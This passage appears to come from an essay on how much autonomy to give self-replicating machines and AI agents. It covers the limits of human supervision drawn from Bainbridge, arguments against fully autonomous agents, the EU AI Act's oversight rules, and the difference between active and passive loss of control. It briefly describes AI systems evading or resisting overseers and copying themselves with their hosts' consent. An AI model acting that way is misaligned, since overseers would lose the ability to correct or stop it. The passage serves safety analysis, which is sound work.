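A program with few possible responses may have none that fits an unforeseen situation, which is another reason to limit its autonomy. Letting the machine interpret its orders sensibly instead of literally could help, but it also reduces people's control, according to an argument by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that Uuk and colleagues summarise. A machine that follows orders literally is dangerous, like the driver who takes his bulldozer into a full parking lot. One that works out what people probably meant is safer in that respect, but people can no longer predict exactly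 what it will do. At the extreme, a machine acts without orders on what it believes people would approve of, which Yampolskiy considers a loss of control in itself.

A simple program can stop and ask instead of interpreting its instructions. This works if it can detect situations it isn't able to handle and if stopping is safe, as it is for a digger but not for an aircraft in flight.

Copying should have tighter limits than almost anything else a machine does. People can switch off a single unwanted copy, but each new generation makes the decision to allow copying harder to reverse. Copying also multiplies the effect of every other permission the machine has, as the *N*-copy example shows. If people must approve each new copy, their attention limits how fast the machines can multiply, much as the supply of microchips from Earth would limit the lunar factories.

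These considerations suggest different levels for different decisions. The settings below are one possible arrangement for a self-replicating factory with a simple program.

| Decision | Time available | Can people undo it? | Possible setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a machine that is overheating | Seconds | Usually | The factory acts, then informs people |
| Start a new pit inside the agreed area | Days | Partly | The factory acts unless people object |
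| Build a replica | Months | Less easily with each generation | The factory waits for approval |
| Change the description that replicas inherit | Months | Hardly, once replicas have it | Only people may do it |

Such a scheme does not suit a program that copies itself in seconds, which leaves no time for approval.

### What a human supervisor can catch

Approval is a real check only if the person giving it can judge the decision. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which draws mainly on automated industrial plants, explains why this is difficult. Designers often regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much of the job as they can. This leaves the operator to watch the machine and do whatever couldn't be automated, which tends to be the hardest part of the job.

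People are bad at watching machines that rarely fail. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Managers sometimes make operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm is better at detecting abnormal readings, but someone still has to notice if the alarm breaks.

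A more basic difficulty is that a person can't check each of the computer's decisions as it happens, because designers install the computer to decide faster than a person and take more factors into account. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear on what grounds the person should overrule it. Bainbridge calls this monitoring "an impossible task".

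Automatic control can also hide a growing fault. A controller that keeps a tank at the right temperature will compensate for a leak by increasing the heat, so the temperature looks normal until the heater reaches its limit. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to report unusual control activity as well as unusual results.

When a fault appears, the supervisor may be unable to take over. Operators who ran plants by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone called to an emergency hasn't had that preparation and may be badly out of practice. Knight Capital's engineers were in a similar position when they removed the working code from seven servers.

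Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of supervisors. The first supervisors of automated plants still had the skills they had learned by running the plants manually, but their successors would never acquire those skills. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because they give people so little practice. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) also described a growing class of jobs that combined great responsibility with hardly any work.

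*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which 30 people worked on a simulated control task with different parts automated. In normal conditions, they did best when the computer carried out the actions, but this made recovery worse when the automation failed. Letting the computer choose between options reduced people's workload and left them better informed about the situation, though performance improved only slightly. These results suggest a problem with the common arrangement in which a person approves and a machine does everything else. People may stay more alert if they carry out some of the work themselves.

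As the number of factories grows, the supervisor's problem changes from too little practice to too little time. Suppose each factory raises an alarm once a year. With one factory, the supervisor gets out of practice between alarms. A thousand factories raise about three alarms a day, which is enough to keep a team skilled. A million raise about one every half minute, which leaves the team no time to investigate. If the factories double every year, the population goes from a thousand to a million in ten years, so a team that copes well at the start will fail unless it grows with the population.

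Human supervision can therefore work for replicators that multiply slowly, if people have good alarms, regular practice and a limit on how many units each of them watches. Replicators that multiply in seconds are too fast for people to supervise. For failures that fast, Bainbridge's rule was that designers must provide a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If they can't, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system.

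### Positions on AI agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar rule to AI. It ranks agents by how much the AI model determines what a program does. At the lowest level, the model only produces text. Further up, it chooses which tools to use and when to continue. At the highest level, which the paper argues developers should avoid, the model writes and runs new code beyond limits that people have set.

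*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) examines how giving up human control affects 14 values, including privacy, efficiency and safety. Risks to safety, security and privacy rise with autonomy. For five of the values, among them efficiency and helpfulness to users, benefits rise too. The paper concludes that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and that agents under partial human control offer a better balance. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also argues against full autonomy.

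Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This is good evidence for human judgement, but those people had independent sensors and a few minutes to consult them. Supervisors whose only information comes from the machine they supervise have neither advantage.

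Some people who favour full autonomy expect autonomous systems to compensate for human error and irrationality. Others hope that artificial general intelligence, which they expect to be autonomous, will help to solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should still keep some control over any such system that is built. This is reasonable but incomplete, because Bainbridge's work suggests that people can have formal control over a system and still have little effective control.

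Feng and colleagues, who cite the proposal, take a less absolute view. They agree that the risks of level 5 may usually outweigh the benefits, but see two possible exceptions. One is a closed environment where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world. The other is work so complex that a person who intervenes is more likely to introduce errors than to fix them. They also suggest "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body tests an agent and certifies the highest level at which it may run. A change to the agent's tools or surroundings would invalidate the certificate. Running more copies of the agent should also invalidate it, for the reasons in the *N*-copy example, but their certificate scheme has no such condition.

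The proposed ban is narrower than its title suggests. It would allow a fixed program that blocks a worm's packets within seconds, because such a program doesn't write its own code. It also would not have applied to Slammer, which couldn't write code either. A worm like Guan's is a harder case because it works out new attacks as it spreads, and a defence might have to devise new responses just as freely. Guan's worm took about a day and a half to double, so for now people would have time to approve those responses.

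Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind accept that people will delegate a great deal to AI agents and ask how to do it safely. Under their rule of "contract-first decomposition", nobody hands over a task unless someone can verify the result precisely. If a task is too vague or expensive to verify, the delegator splits it into smaller parts until each can be checked. They also worry that in a long chain of delegation, each agent may accept any instruction that isn't plainly forbidden, so a small early misunderstanding passes down unchallenged. If each handover preserved the original intention 95% of the time, ten in a row would preserve it only about 60% of the time. They want agents to question ambiguous requests or refer them to a person.

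The paper proposes this design but reports no experiment with it. Its weakness for replicators is that every part can pass its check while the combined result is harmful. For example, each of Knight Capital's four million trades would have passed as a valid purchase or sale. A verifier would also have to check the total, as the "worm watcher" did at Xerox PARC.

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) gives another reason why methods for delegating to people may not carry over. An employee who misuses authority can be fired or sued, which discourages carelessness. When an AI system misuses authority, the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. Morris's conviction, for example, might deter other programmers, but it couldn't have deterred another copy of his worm. The paper therefore proposes limiting how much authority the system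 has.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, relies heavily on human supervisors. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must suit the system's risks and its level of autonomy. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely. The article also mentions automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, so its drafters knew about at least part of Bainbridge's problem. But making supervisors aware of a bias doesn't give them more time or practice. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the law generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

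Letting an AI drive a car is very different from letting it govern a country, and the economists' idea of a limited set of permitted decisions captures the difference. But the distinction is harder to maintain across a whole society, because people can hand over one task after another, each as limited as driving a car, until they make few important decisions themselves.

### Handing over control willingly

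Uuk and colleagues adopt the International AI Safety Report's distinction between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, an AI system evades or resists the people overseeing it. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems because they trust them or because their competitors are doing the same, and the decisions then become too complex or obscure for people to oversee in practice.

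A gradual handover has no single moment that people can try to detect, unlike an escape, which might begin with a copy on a computer where it shouldn't be. Each step is voluntary and usually sensible. The off switch keeps working, but using it becomes more disruptive as people forget how to manage without the machine. If 10% of the people who can run a plant by hand leave each year and nobody trains replacements, half of them will be gone in less than seven years, even if the machinery stays the same.

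Competition makes it hard for any one firm to stop giving its machines more autonomy. A company that checks every decision its machines make has higher costs than a rival that checks one in ten, and it may lose its customers before the rival has its first serious accident. Each firm therefore has a reason to cut its checks, even though all of them might prefer a rule requiring more.

People can delegate decisions to machines without losing control. Machines have run lifts and telephone exchanges for generations, and few people would want the operators back. Delegation becomes a loss of control when people can no longer take the decisions back without unacceptable harm or expense. An organisation can find out how close it is to that point by choosing a day to switch the system off. The staff would learn what has come to depend on the system and get some of the practice that Bainbridge thought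 they needed.

The evidence on escape is little help here. Uuk and colleagues left passive loss of control out of their review, and tests of whether a model can copy itself don't measure how much people rely on it. Self-copying and reliance can also reinforce each other. People have little reason to remove a copy that does useful work, so useful copies could spread with the consent of the people hosting them. By the time the copies did something unacceptable, those people might rely on them too much to switch them off.
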